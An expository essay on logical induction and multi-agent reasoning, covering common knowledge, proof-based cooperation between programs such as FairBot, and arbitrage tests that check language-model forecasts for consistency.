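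A single messy guest would see only clean faces and react at the first ring. If there were two, each would see one messy face, notice that the other guest did not react at the first ring, and react at the second. Three messy guests would react at the third ring, but only if everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows that somebody is messy. Before the announcement, the guests had only the first two of these three levels of knowledge. The announcement added the third and every level above it.

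The standard formal definition of common knowledge treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds. An agent knows a proposition if it holds in every world consistent with the agent's information. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so every agent knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. By this definition, the 87,653rd digit of π is common knowledge among all agents at all times.

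Under the usual axioms, common knowledge of a fact extends to everything the fact implies. Suppose a bank publishes an encryption key that is the product of two large primes. The primes follow from the key, so they count as common knowledge, even though the key is useful only because outsiders can't find them. A logical inductor departs from each of these axioms.

| Usual axiom about knowledge | What holds for a logical inductor, taking "knows" to mean "prices above 0.95" |
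|---|---|
| Whatever an agent knows is true | On any given day, a false sentence can have a high price |
| An agent knows everything that holds in all worlds | Prices approach 1 for theorems that a fast program can list, with no deadline |
| An agent that knows two facts knows both together | Two unrelated sentences at 0.96 can have a joint price of about 0.92 |
| An agent knows what it knows and what it doesn't | It learns its own current prices, except those very close to the threshold |

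### Does coordination need common knowledge?

Common knowledge is hard to obtain even for omniscient agents, because the slightest doubt destroys it. If A thinks there is a 1% chance that B missed an announcement, A doesn't know that B knows about it, so common knowledge fails at the second level. Uncertainty about timing is also enough to prevent it. If B will certainly read a message but might read it now or a minute from now, each further level of knowledge takes a little longer to form, and there is no finite time at which all the levels hold.

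Agents can often coordinate without common knowledge. Suppose Alice and Bob want to eat wherever a favourite chef is cooking tonight. The chef is equally likely to be at either of two restaurants, and only Alice knows which. Each gets 1 if both go to the right restaurant, 0 for staying home, and −2 for going out in any other case. Alice sends Bob a message naming the restaurant, which has a 1% chance of getting lost. If she then goes there, and Bob goes whenever the message arrives, Alice averages 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 and Bob averages 0.99. Neither would gain by deviating.

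Extra confirmation can undo this, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein found in a version of the problem. Suppose the phones automatically confirm each message, then each confirmation, until one gets lost. If Alice sees no confirmation, either her message was lost (probability 0.01) or Bob's confirmation was (0.0099). Bob is therefore slightly more likely than not to have heard nothing, in which case he stays at home. Going would earn Alice about −0.51 on average, so she stays at home too. If Bob has the message but no sign that Alice saw his confirmation, the odds that she didn't see it are the same, so he also stays at home. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations, so the two never meet.

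One conclusion is that coordination sometimes needs full common knowledge, and that even a great many levels of knowledge are not enough. But people with such phones do meet for dinner, which suggests that the model of rationality is wrong. A bounded agent might not distinguish seven confirmations from eight. If Alice and Bob both treat "five or more" as a single case and always go out in that case, the argument can no longer proceed one confirmation at a time, and going out is an equilibrium. This does not explain why the threshold should be five.

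The argument also assumes that each player is sure the other will follow it to the end. This matters in a pricing game where two players each name an amount up to $100 and both receive the lower of the two. Whoever named the lower amount also gets a $10 bonus, but neither player gets it if they tie. A player who expects $100 should say $99, a player who expects $99 should say $98, and so on, so the only equilibrium is for both to say zero. Players who have to guess each other's answers may name amounts far above zero, and both then earn more than they would with common knowledge. This benefit shrinks as they get better at predicting each other.

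### Common belief with room for doubt

In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker notion than common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. When Alice's message gets through without confirmation, Bob is certain of it and Alice is 99% sure that he has it, so the restaurant is common 0.99-belief, even though Alice's 1% doubt rules out common knowledge.

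Their agents are still omniscient about mathematics, but the definition suggests a similar one for two logical inductors, A and B. Let φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … be theorems that a fast program can list but whose proofs are too long for either inductor to find in time, and set p at 0.9. A and B reach level 1 on day n if both assign φ<sub>n</sub> a probability above 0.9 that day. They reach level 2 if both also assign a probability above 0.9 to the sentence "A and B reach level 1 on day n", and so on.

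Provability induction is enough to prove that A and B eventually reach any given level and stay there. It gives level 1 directly, so the sentence "A and B reach level 1 on day n" is true for every n from some day on. Each such sentence is about what two programs output, so the axioms can prove it, and a fast program can write it down without running either inductor. These sentences are therefore another list of theorems, and applying provability induction to them gives level 2. Repeating this step gives every finite level. The dates below are invented to show the pattern.

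| Level | Holds on every day from |
|---|---|
| 1: both believe φ<sub>n</sub> | day 1,000 |
| 2: both believe that level 1 holds | day 50,000 |
| 3: both believe that level 2 holds | day 3,000,000 |

Common p-belief requires every level of belief to hold on the same day. This argument doesn't show that they do, because each level may start later than the one before. The agents are like people who never know exactly when a message arrives. A few levels are enough for many purposes, as three are for the three messy guests. But the theory doesn't specify when each level starts, so the agents can't use it to tell how many levels they have reached.

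Whether two inductors could reach all the levels on the same day is a matter of conjecture. One way to try is with a self-referential sentence. Let E<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "on day n, both inductors price φ<sub>n</sub> and this sentence above 0.9". If level 1 holds and both inductors give E<sub>n</sub> a high price, E<sub>n</sub> is true. If either gives it a low price, it is false, so high and low prices would both be correct. Even if both prices were high, the remaining levels wouldn't follow at once, because an inductor's prices respect implication only in the limit. An omniscient agent that gives E<sub>n</sub> 90%, by contrast, also gives at least 90% to everything E<sub>n</sub> implies.

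### Would two inductors agree?

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two Bayesians have the same prior and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Monderer and Samet showed that if the probabilities are only common p-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − p), or 0.02 when p is 0.99.

No agreement theorem of this kind seems to exist for logical inductors. The known proofs assume that agents are omniscient about mathematics and share a prior, while two inductors can order their traders differently. Even without exchanging views, inductors come to agree on many things, such as listed theorems and the frequencies of pseudorandom moves. But if the axioms neither prove nor disprove a sentence, inductor A's price for it could settle at 0.3 and B's at 0.6, and no proof would ever correct either price.

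Even when the axioms decide every sentence, a difference in computing power can prevent two inductors from agreeing. Let χ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "A's price for this sentence on day n is below 0.5", and suppose that B's traders have enough time to run A. A's price approaches 0.5 by paradox resistance, while B's price approaches the truth, which is 0 or 1, so the difference between their prices approaches one half. B could announce its price before A sets its own, but A's price might change in response, so B would have to predict the effect of its own announcement. Whether inductors with equal computing power come to agree when they exchange prices appears to be an open question.

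### From prices to proofs

Mutual belief can sustain defection as well as cooperation. Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma every day, and each cooperates if its price for "the other cooperates today" is above 0.9. If both cooperate every day from some day on, the sentences for those days are all provable, so their prices approach 1 and the players keep cooperating. If both instead defect every day from some day on, the prices approach 0 and they keep defecting. The logical induction criterion does not determine which pattern occurs.

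Programs that can read each other's source code can also act on a proof instead of a price. The simplest such program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, without reasoning about the opponent. When both players submit this program, neither gains by submitting something else, so the pair is what Moshe Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium in 2004. But both programs defect if their code differs at all, even by a comment.

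Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a more flexible program called FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
  if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:  cooperate
  otherwise:                                                      defect
```

If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious, because each seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate, which suggests that both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

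The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a system such as Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, where □P means "P has a proof", then it also proves P. For example, if the system could prove that the Riemann hypothesis is true if it has a proof, it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, whether or not the hypothesis is true. This is surprising because the first statement seems safe to assert.

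Let P be the claim that both FairBots cooperate. If P has a proof, then each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, and so each cooperates. Arithmetic can verify this from the source code, so it proves □P → P. Löb's theorem then gives P. The steps inside the theorem show how it avoids the regress:

1. Gödel's technique for self-reference supplies a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate", or □ψ → P.
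2. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → P has one too. Arithmetic can check the proof of ψ, so it also proves □ψ. Together these give a proof of P.
3. If P has a proof, both programs cooperate. So if ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is ψ itself, so steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of ψ.
5. Since ψ has a proof, step 3 implies that both programs cooperate.

The argument doesn't have to work through the chain "A proves that B proves that A proves...", and the two programs don't have to be alike. Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBots written in different programming languages, or using different proof systems, still cooperate if the proof systems share enough axioms to carry out the argument.

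Whether two copies of a program cooperate depends on which action requires a proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a reversed version of FairBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Let P be the claim that two such programs both defect. Again □P → P holds, so by Löb's theorem they defect against each other, whereas two copies of FairBot, which defects by default, cooperate.

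FairBot also has a weakness. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which gets it 0.6 when defecting would get it 1. A variant called PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. The second test needs a slightly stronger proof system, which assumes that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. To show that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, PrudentBot has to rule out a proof that this program cooperates. It can't do so without assuming consistency, because an inconsistent system proves every statement.

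### Limiting the length of the search

These programs consider proofs of any length, so no computer can run them. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version for programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters. Nearly everyone he asked had expected two such FairBots to exhaust their searches and defect. The few who expected cooperation gave invalid reasons, such as that cooperating would be better for both.

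Critch and colleagues show that a short limit on proof length can make the trusting program lose to an opponent that always defects. With a limit of ten characters, the program can't write down even the obvious proof that the opponent will defect, so it cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

For two FairBots with limit k, every step of Löb's argument now has a length, and the lengths have to fit within k. One way to arrange this is to replace ψ with

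ψ(k): "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then both programs cooperate".

Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. In a well-designed system, checking the proof from inside the system takes a fixed multiple of √k characters. Adding the remaining steps gives a proof of cooperation whose length is a multiple of √k plus a multiple of log k. For large k, this length is less than k, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. This argument establishes ψ(k) for all large k at once, and its length, N characters, doesn't depend on k.

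A proof for a particular k adds a line substituting k into the general result. The whole proof is then roughly 2N characters long, plus the digits of k and a small constant. Once this length is below √k, the condition inside ψ(k) is met and both programs cooperate. If the fixed part were 10,000 characters, for example, k would have to be slightly above 100 million.

The argument therefore requires a compact proof system. In textbook arithmetic, 5 is written as "the successor of the successor of … zero", so writing k takes about k symbols and leaves no room for the proof. Critch assumes binary numbers, which take about log k symbols, and lets proofs define abbreviations. In general, the proof length the programs search must grow faster than the number of characters needed to encode and check a proof about log k characters long. The theorem guarantees that some threshold for k exists but doesn't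 give its value.

The result extends to two different programs if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, and searches further when the opponent's code is longer. With efficient encoding, it is enough to add slightly more than 6ℓ² characters to the search limit for an opponent whose code has ℓ characters, which is about six million for an opponent of 1,000 characters. Any two such programs cooperate once both their basic limits, before this addition, are above some threshold.

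Limiting proof length only weakly limits computing time. If a program tries all strings in alphabetical order, as Critch and colleagues assume for simplicity, even proofs of 100 binary digits require about 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. The agents are bounded because their searches eventually end, but none could finish in a realistic time. Critch and colleagues expect the results to hold for practical theorem provers that search more cleverly. They also argue that a program could save effort by first trying the hypotheses that would close the loop between the two agents.

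*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) later specified a concrete proof system for such programs and checked the theory in Lean, a language for machine-verified proofs. The checked results include a proof that two FairBots cooperate when their limit is large enough. Some other outcomes still depend on an open question about proof lengths, and the paper states this dependence as a theorem.

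### What reading code achieves

Proof-based cooperation works in a single encounter, where the guarantees for logical inductors don't apply. It also selects one outcome, whereas the folk theorem for BRIAs allows many. Mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is neither a Nash nor a correlated equilibrium, so programs that cooperate this way do better than either concept predicts.

Critch argues that no program can profit by defecting at the last moment against a FairBot. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Once the first has settled on cooperating, the second would seem to make a mistake by not printing "defect", since its printout can't affect the other room. But the first cooperates only after proving that the second will cooperate, so it would not have cooperated with a program that was going to defect.

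In practice, the main difficulty is proving anything about code that somebody else wrote. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament gave arbitrary programs access to each other's source code, but analysing that code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

Programs can cooperate without proofs by simulating each other, as long as each simulation has some chance of stopping. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that usually simulate the opponent and respond to the result, but with some small probability act without simulating. Suppose each program cooperates outright 5% of the time and otherwise copies what the simulated opponent does. Two such programs simulate each other to an average depth of about 20, and the innermost one cooperates, so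 all the others do too. However, a program that always defects exploits this strategy in 5% of games. The two programs in matching pennies that simulated each other forever had no such stopping rule.

Agents may also see only part of each other's design. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the opponent's possible programs instead of the actual code. This reduces to the setting of FairBot if the distribution always identifies the right program, and to the ordinary game, where both players defect, if it never depends on the opponent. In principle a logical inductor could supply such a distribution, but nobody appears to have connected the two theories.

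### Simpler games as past rounds

Abram Demski, one of Oesterheld's co-authors on BRIAs, suggests a route to cooperation that does use an inductor's kind of learning. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) starts with a chess player who imagines moving a bishop, follows the line to a loss, and makes a different move. The imagined game never took place, but the real move depends on it, so Demski calls the real game later in "logical time". He offers this as an aid to intuition and doesn't want anyone to formalise it.

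An agent facing a hard problem can look at similar problems small enough to work out, such as the same game between the same players when they have less time to think. The agent can treat those versions as earlier rounds, even if it will play the real game only once. It could then play tit-for-tat in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating if the opponent cooperated in the previous version.

For example, suppose two programs have 1,000 steps each. Each looks at the version with 100 steps, in which each looks at the version with ten. Both simply cooperate in the ten-step version, so tit-for-tat leads them to cooperate at 100 steps and then at 1,000. If B's program instead defects whenever it has at least 100 steps, A sees this in the 100-step version and defects at 1,000, so B gets 0.2 instead of 0.6. If A didn't play tit-for-tat, B would have no reason to care about the shorter versions.

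Logical induction fits this picture because an inductor can learn from small cases and predict even a much more powerful agent if that agent settles into a reliable pattern. But an inductor that only maximises its expected payoff for the current decision doesn't play tit-for-tat. Demski notes that such agents ignore how their choices affect the other versions of the game, and that this leaves them worse off even in the current one. Their play tends towards correlated equilibria, and the only correlated equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

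Treating a single game as a repeated one also introduces the many equilibria of repeated games, including some in which both players nearly always defect. A player has to learn how its opponent behaves while teaching the opponent to behave better, and Demski sees no accepted account of how to balance the two. Repeating the whole repeated game doesn't help, because the result is just a longer repeated game.

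Being later in logical time isn't always an advantage. In Chicken, a player that goes straight without examining its opponent is early in logical time. An opponent that examines this player learns that it will go straight, so the opponent does best to swerve.

In the comments on Demski's post, dranorter objected that agents may have neither the ability nor the incentive to use the same imaginary history. Suppose A treats versions of the game with less thinking time as the past, while B treats versions with smaller stakes as the past. A finds that B cooperated when it had 100 steps, so A cooperates. B finds that A defected when only a dollar was at stake, so B defects. Both play tit-for-tat, but A gets 0 and B gets 1. Logical induction doesn't specify which versions count as earlier rounds. Two FairBots don't need a shared history, because each proves a claim about the game they are actually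 playing.

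## Has logical induction been useful for modern AI systems?

People who say logical induction has little practical use for AI may mean that nobody can run the algorithm on a problem of useful size, that nobody has designed a working system with the theory, or that the theory doesn't help people understand the systems they build. The algorithm is too slow, as even its inventors accept, but the other two claims are harder to judge.

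### The cost of running the algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and call their runtime "abysmal". They don't give a figure, because the runtime depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices.

MarketMaker's search alone is far too slow. If the traders trade on 20 sentences and all prices are in whole cents, there are 101<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>40</sup>, possible lists of prices. For each list, MarketMaker has to check the combined trader's gains in about a million combinations of true and false. The gain it may allow also halves every day, so the prices have to become finer. If they become twice as fine each day, the number of possible lists grows about a millionfold daily. Budgeter adds more computation, because the formula that limits a trader's order contains many copies of that order,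 and the number of copies grows exponentially with the number of sentences.

The growing list of traders causes a different delay. The kth trader joins on day k, and there are about a trillion programs of 40 bits, the length of five typed characters. A useful trader of that length might not join until about day one trillion, which would take 35 years even if each day's calculation took a millisecond. A better ordering would bring useful traders forward, but choosing it would require knowing which ones were useful. The algorithm can't save time by dropping unpromising traders either. The criterion requires it to run them all, because even a tiny share of unlimited gains is unlimited.

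A Python implementation written for teaching avoids this problem by having the user supply the traders. Its worked example has three sentences, including "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is mortal". One trader buys a share in the first sentence if it costs less than about 80 cents, and the program finds a price at which the trader orders nothing. The example shows that the definitions can be turned into working code, but it's too small to show whether such a program would learn anything useful about mathematics or another agent.

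Even with faster computers and a better implementation, no program can calculate in general when an inductor's prices will become accurate, although the inductor may still learn a particular pattern quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days it needs to learn, but they leave its size open.

Users also can't direct the algorithm to the question they care about. For example, they can't tell it to concentrate on sentences related to Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). This would be a serious handicap for an agent about to negotiate with another program, because the agent needs to predict that program right away.

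Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a smaller version of the algorithm for a limited subject. It would use only very fast traders and find nearly stable prices with a standard approximation method, such as gradient descent. They say its usefulness "remains to be tested", and the amount of computation the full algorithm needs doesn't settle whether the smaller version would be useful.

### Scoring language models by arbitrage

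In current practice, the closest thing to logical induction's market is a test for language models that make forecasts. The tester asks a model for the probabilities of several related claims and treats the answers as prices. The model's score is the profit available to an arbitrageur, a trader who makes money from inconsistent prices without taking risk.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats the model's probabilities as prices offered by a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader used in prediction markets. An arbitrageur who moves the price of a claim from p to q receives

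ln(q/p) dollars if the claim is true,
ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false,

where a negative amount is a loss.

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 60% and its negation 50%. The arbitrageur lowers the first price to about 0.55 and the second to about 0.45. If the claim is true, the arbitrageur loses 8.6 cents on the first trade and gains 9.6 on the second. If it's false, the first trade gains 11.7 cents and the second loses 10.6. The profit is about one cent either way. In general, if the claim has probability a and its negation b, the largest profit the arbitrageur can guarantee is

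−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

which is zero only when a + b = 1.

A model fails a check if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01.

| Probability of the claim | Probability of its negation | Sum | Guaranteed profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.0102 | fail |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.0016 | pass |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.0158 | fail |

The last two rows have the same sum, but only one fails, because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1. If the negation has a probability of 99%, the claim should have 1%, but the model assigns it 5%, five times as much.

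Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ask language models about events generated from data on stock returns and calculate the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee. As an invented example, suppose a model gives these probabilities for a share's return next month:

- 30% for a gain of more than 5%
- 20% for a gain of more than 5% but no more than 10%
- 15% for a gain of more than 10%

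A bookmaker can buy a one-dollar ticket on the first event for 30 cents and sell tickets on the other two for 35. The payouts cancel whatever the share does, which leaves 5 cents. With dozens of overlapping events, such combinations are hard to find by hand. Andrews and Sarkar use linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under many constraints. In a problem of this kind, the program chooses the stakes x<sub>j</sub> to maximise v, subject to

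Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>j</sub>·(t<sub>j</sub> − p<sub>j</sub>) ≥ v for every possible outcome,

where p<sub>j</sub> is the model's probability for event j, and t<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The stakes need some limit, because doubling every bet would double the profit.

Andrews and Sarkar find substantial incoherence in the models' forecasts. The incoherence grows when the events have richer logical relationships, and adding irrelevant details can increase it about tenfold. A method that didn't compare related answers could easily miss it. Comparing related answers also doesn't require knowing what happened, so it works for future events.

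Such tests can miss errors because coherent forecasts can still be wrong. A model that described an imaginary stock market with perfect consistency would give the bookmaker no profit, but it could be wrong about every share. This matters more if developers train models to be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar discuss training strategies that might help, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes "bounded Dutch books" as both a definition of understanding and a training objective for language models.

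### Do these tests come from logical induction?

The ideas behind these tests are much older than logical induction. Andrews and Sarkar build on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, who used Dutch books in 1937 to defend the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues present their criterion as a weaker form of the same standard. Because the tests and logical induction share this origin, their similarity isn't evidence that one led to the other. The phrase "bounded Dutch books" is closer to logical induction, whose criterion roughly forbids Dutch books that an efficient algorithm can construct. But the bound could equally be on the stakes or the number of claims, so the phrase alone doesn't establish a connection.

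The two arbitrage measures also don't test what is new in logical induction. They apply to one batch of answers, while a logical inductor sets prices for traders over an endless series of days as a deductive process reveals proofs. A logical inductor could even fail them, because its prices may be inconsistent on any finite number of days.

These tests are fair to a bounded forecaster because the claims are related in simple ways, such as one being the negation of another. If the questions included remote digits of π, the model would have to get those digits right to avoid every Dutch book. Logical induction could help here because it limits the arbitrageur's computing time too.

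A test based on logical induction would measure how traders' profits grow as they bet against a model's probabilities. The tester could ask the model a long series of questions about what programs output, let simple traders with fixed budgets bet, and reveal the answers later. Suppose the model overprices one recognisable kind of question by 5 cents. A trader who sells one share each time makes about $5 over 100 questions and $500 over 10,000. If the model learned from the answers, the trader's profit might level off at $20. A model with fixed weights and no record of earlier questions would keep making the same mistake, so the profit would keep growing.

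No logical inductor can run in polynomial time, so a deterministic language model with a modest time limit per question can't meet the full logical induction criterion. But this result doesn't help an engineer choose between two models, because it gives no estimate of their losses on ordinary questions.

So there is little evidence that logical induction has guided the design of real systems. The two arbitrage tests are useful, but one could develop them from de Finetti's work alone.

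### Language models in program games

Language models can read and write code, so they could play games in which each player submits a program and sees the other's source code. A model that has to judge whether another program will cooperate faces almost purely logical uncertainty, because the code already determines the answer.

Logical induction predicts almost nothing about a short experiment of this kind. Its theorems are about a reasoner that keeps learning over an infinite series of questions, so a model could misjudge a hundred opponents without contradicting those theorems.

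Proof-based cooperation gives a more definite prediction, that two FairBots with large enough proof-search limits cooperate even if their code differs. But this applies only to programs that search for proofs, and programs written by language models might cooperate for other reasons. The models might have reproduced a familiar strategy such as tit-for-tat, or written programs that check whether the opponent's code is identical to their own. Renaming a variable in one program would help to separate these explanations, because a program that cooperates only with exact copies would then defect, while a FairBot would still cooperate.

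An experiment could test logical induction more directly by asking a model for the probability that each of thousands of programs cooperates, with each result revealed later. The programs would be too slow to trace, and 70% of them would cooperate. An inductor's probabilities should approach 0.7 if no efficient method distinguishes the cooperators, and should become more accurate than a constant 0.7 if one does. Settling near 0.7 would be weak support for the theory, since a program that only counted past results would do the same. Testing whether the model can use patterns in the code to predict better than counting would be more informative.

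### Does the comparison with Solomonoff induction hold?

Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction with Solomonoff induction rather than with practical methods of inference. Solomonoff induction is even less practical, since no program can compute it. But its basic recipe of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complicated ones is now common in machine learning. Ensemble methods, which combine several models in this way, often predict well. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will provide a similar recipe for logical uncertainty, in which experts look for mistakes in a shared forecast.

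This comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a theory must be runnable to be useful. Exact probability theory is also often too slow to use, so practitioners rely on approximations. But the comparison is weak evidence that logical induction will prove useful. The practical methods could resemble Solomonoff's theory without having come from it. Even if they did come from it, many other impractical theories have had no such success.

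Shrinking both methods to a practical size is a better test of the analogy. Suppose a Solomonoff-style forecaster has 1,000 experts with equal starting weights. It forecasts the weighted average of their probabilities, then multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what happened. This smaller version keeps a useful guarantee that, after any number of rounds, it has given the actual sequence of events at least a thousandth of the probability that the best expert gave it. It is also fast, since each update takes about one multiplication per expert.

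A market with 1,000 traders keeps a guarantee too. Give each trader a budget of $1 and a weight of 1/1,000, and suppose that one of them is G dollars ahead. After weighting, the other 999 can have lost at most 99.9 cents between them. MarketMaker keeps the combined trader's total gain below $1, so

G/1,000 − 0.999 < 1,

which means that G is less than $1,999. This limit holds on every day, with no need to wait for the long run.

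Finding the prices is the difficult step, because MarketMaker has to solve for all the sentences together and no known method does this quickly for every set of traders. The expert forecaster has no comparable step. Simple traders can make the problem much easier. In the two-trader example, each order was a straight-line function of the price, so the prices could be found with algebra. A practical market would probably need such restrictions, and nobody knows how much they would reduce the theory's ability to find patterns.

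The analogy therefore holds for the guarantee but not for the amount of computation required. Logical induction is also much newer, published in 2016, whereas Solomonoff published his theory in 1964. Ten years without a practical method clearly derived from logical induction don't settle whether it will lead to one.

Garrabrant and colleagues also hope engineers will be able to justify practical shortcuts by relating them to an ideal method with known properties. They cite auto-encoding variational Bayes, a neural-network method that researchers can relate to exact Bayesian inference. Andrews and Sarkar's test similarly relates forecasts to an ideal, but it uses de Finetti's.

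### Does the theory help people understand agents?

A theory can improve how researchers think even if it doesn't produce better software. In 2020, Critch, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, scored ten areas of AI research by how much they might help prevent AI from causing a disaster comparable to human extinction. One of them was agent foundations, the study of basic definitions and theorems about agents.

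| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 6/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 3/10 |

Agent foundations has the highest educational score of all ten areas. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, and the one for agent foundations covers decision theory and game theory as well as logical induction.

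Critch gives the field a low score for helpfulness partly because of the risk of misuse. He worries that a better understanding of decisions could help advertisers control public opinion, or help someone build a powerful decision-making system that is bad for humanity. He recommends applying the field's results to areas such as interpretability, fairness and accountability. He gives the field a high educational score because he thinks it does the best job of questioning faulty assumptions about safety.

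Critch illustrates the need for such scrutiny with a calculation. If AI systems perform some operation a million times, being just 55% sure that every instance is safe requires an average confidence of about 99.99994% in each one. Logical induction's guarantees fall far short of this standard because they permit any finite number of mistakes. The theory is still educational in Critch's sense, since it shows what happens without the assumption that agents know every consequence of their beliefs.

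Critch classifies agent foundations, the field that produced logical induction, among problems involving a single AI system. About half his reason for writing the assessment was a concern that research on one person and one system isn't enough to keep society safe. By his classification, agent foundations doesn't directly address the many-agent problems he considers neglected.

The theory also has gaps as an account of reasoning. An agent deciding whether to cooperate may ask what would follow if its program output "defect". If the program actually outputs "cooperate", the question supposes something logically impossible. Inductors may have sensible beliefs about such questions before a proof is found, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that they do. The theory doesn't explain how people invent new explanations, either. An inductor finds them by going through every possible efficient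 trader, whereas people such as Einstein, who developed general relativity, do not search this way.

### Actions and goals as beliefs

Some researchers now want to build a theory of agents on logical induction even though they consider the criterion far too demanding. They object, for example, that an inductor must eventually predict every digit of π, while a sensible agent could settle for noticing that the digits look random. One suggestion is to require only that traders who are simple by some measure can't exploit the prices. But if simplicity means having a short program, the objection remains, because a short program can compute the digits of π. The restriction would have to limit running time as well.

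Their research plan uses an inductor's ability to learn about its own beliefs. Suppose a motor raises a robot's arm whenever the robot's inductor assigns a high probability to "my arm will rise". The inductor can learn that believing this statement makes it true. On this view, an action is a belief that comes true because the agent holds it, and a goal is a likely statement whose truth depends on such beliefs. They want a form of game theory in which the players' moves and payoffs follow from their beliefs instead of being listed at the start. This would address Fallenstein and colleagues' complaint that game theory treats players as special objects.

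The definition of an action is too broad as it stands. If a famous investor's belief that a bank will fail makes depositors withdraw their money, the belief comes true because the investor holds it. Few people would call the bank's failure one of the investor's actions.

Another part of the plan reinterprets the five-and-ten problem. The agent that keeps taking 5 could be acting on a preference for 5 rather than making a mistake, with the order of its traders determining its preferences. That may be a reasonable way to predict the agent, but it doesn't help an owner who wanted the agent to earn the larger reward, and it makes it hard to call any stable habit a mistake.

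A related model describes an agent as a belief web, a network in which each belief is roughly consistent with its neighbours but not necessarily with all the others. Traders play a similar role in logical induction, since each can correct one local inconsistency. The belief-web model would add layers of concepts built from simpler concepts. Logical induction has only two layers, sentences and traders, and traders can't trade in one another.

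Belief webs also treat goals as beliefs, which creates a problem. Suppose a runner has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't, and expects to train with probability 25%. Her overall chance of winning is 12%. If she represents her goal by fixing that chance at 28%, she can restore consistency by raising the probability of training to 75%, even though a runner who wants to win should just train. If she fixes the chance above 36%, even being certain to train isn't enough, so she has to distort her other beliefs.

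The proposed solution is to nudge the belief in winning upward instead of fixing its value. Evidence constrains the 36% and the 4%, but not the probability of training, because whatever she believes about it comes true. The nudge therefore raises that probability, possibly to 1, and barely changes the rest.

In this model, several agents could be dense regions of one large web, each trusting changes from inside its own region more than changes from outside. The same theory would then cover both groups of agents and the parts of a single mind. The model is still an informal sketch. It doesn't define when a high-level concept is true or false, and it has no theorem about when two regions would predict each other correctly. A web might also get stuck in a poor equilibrium.
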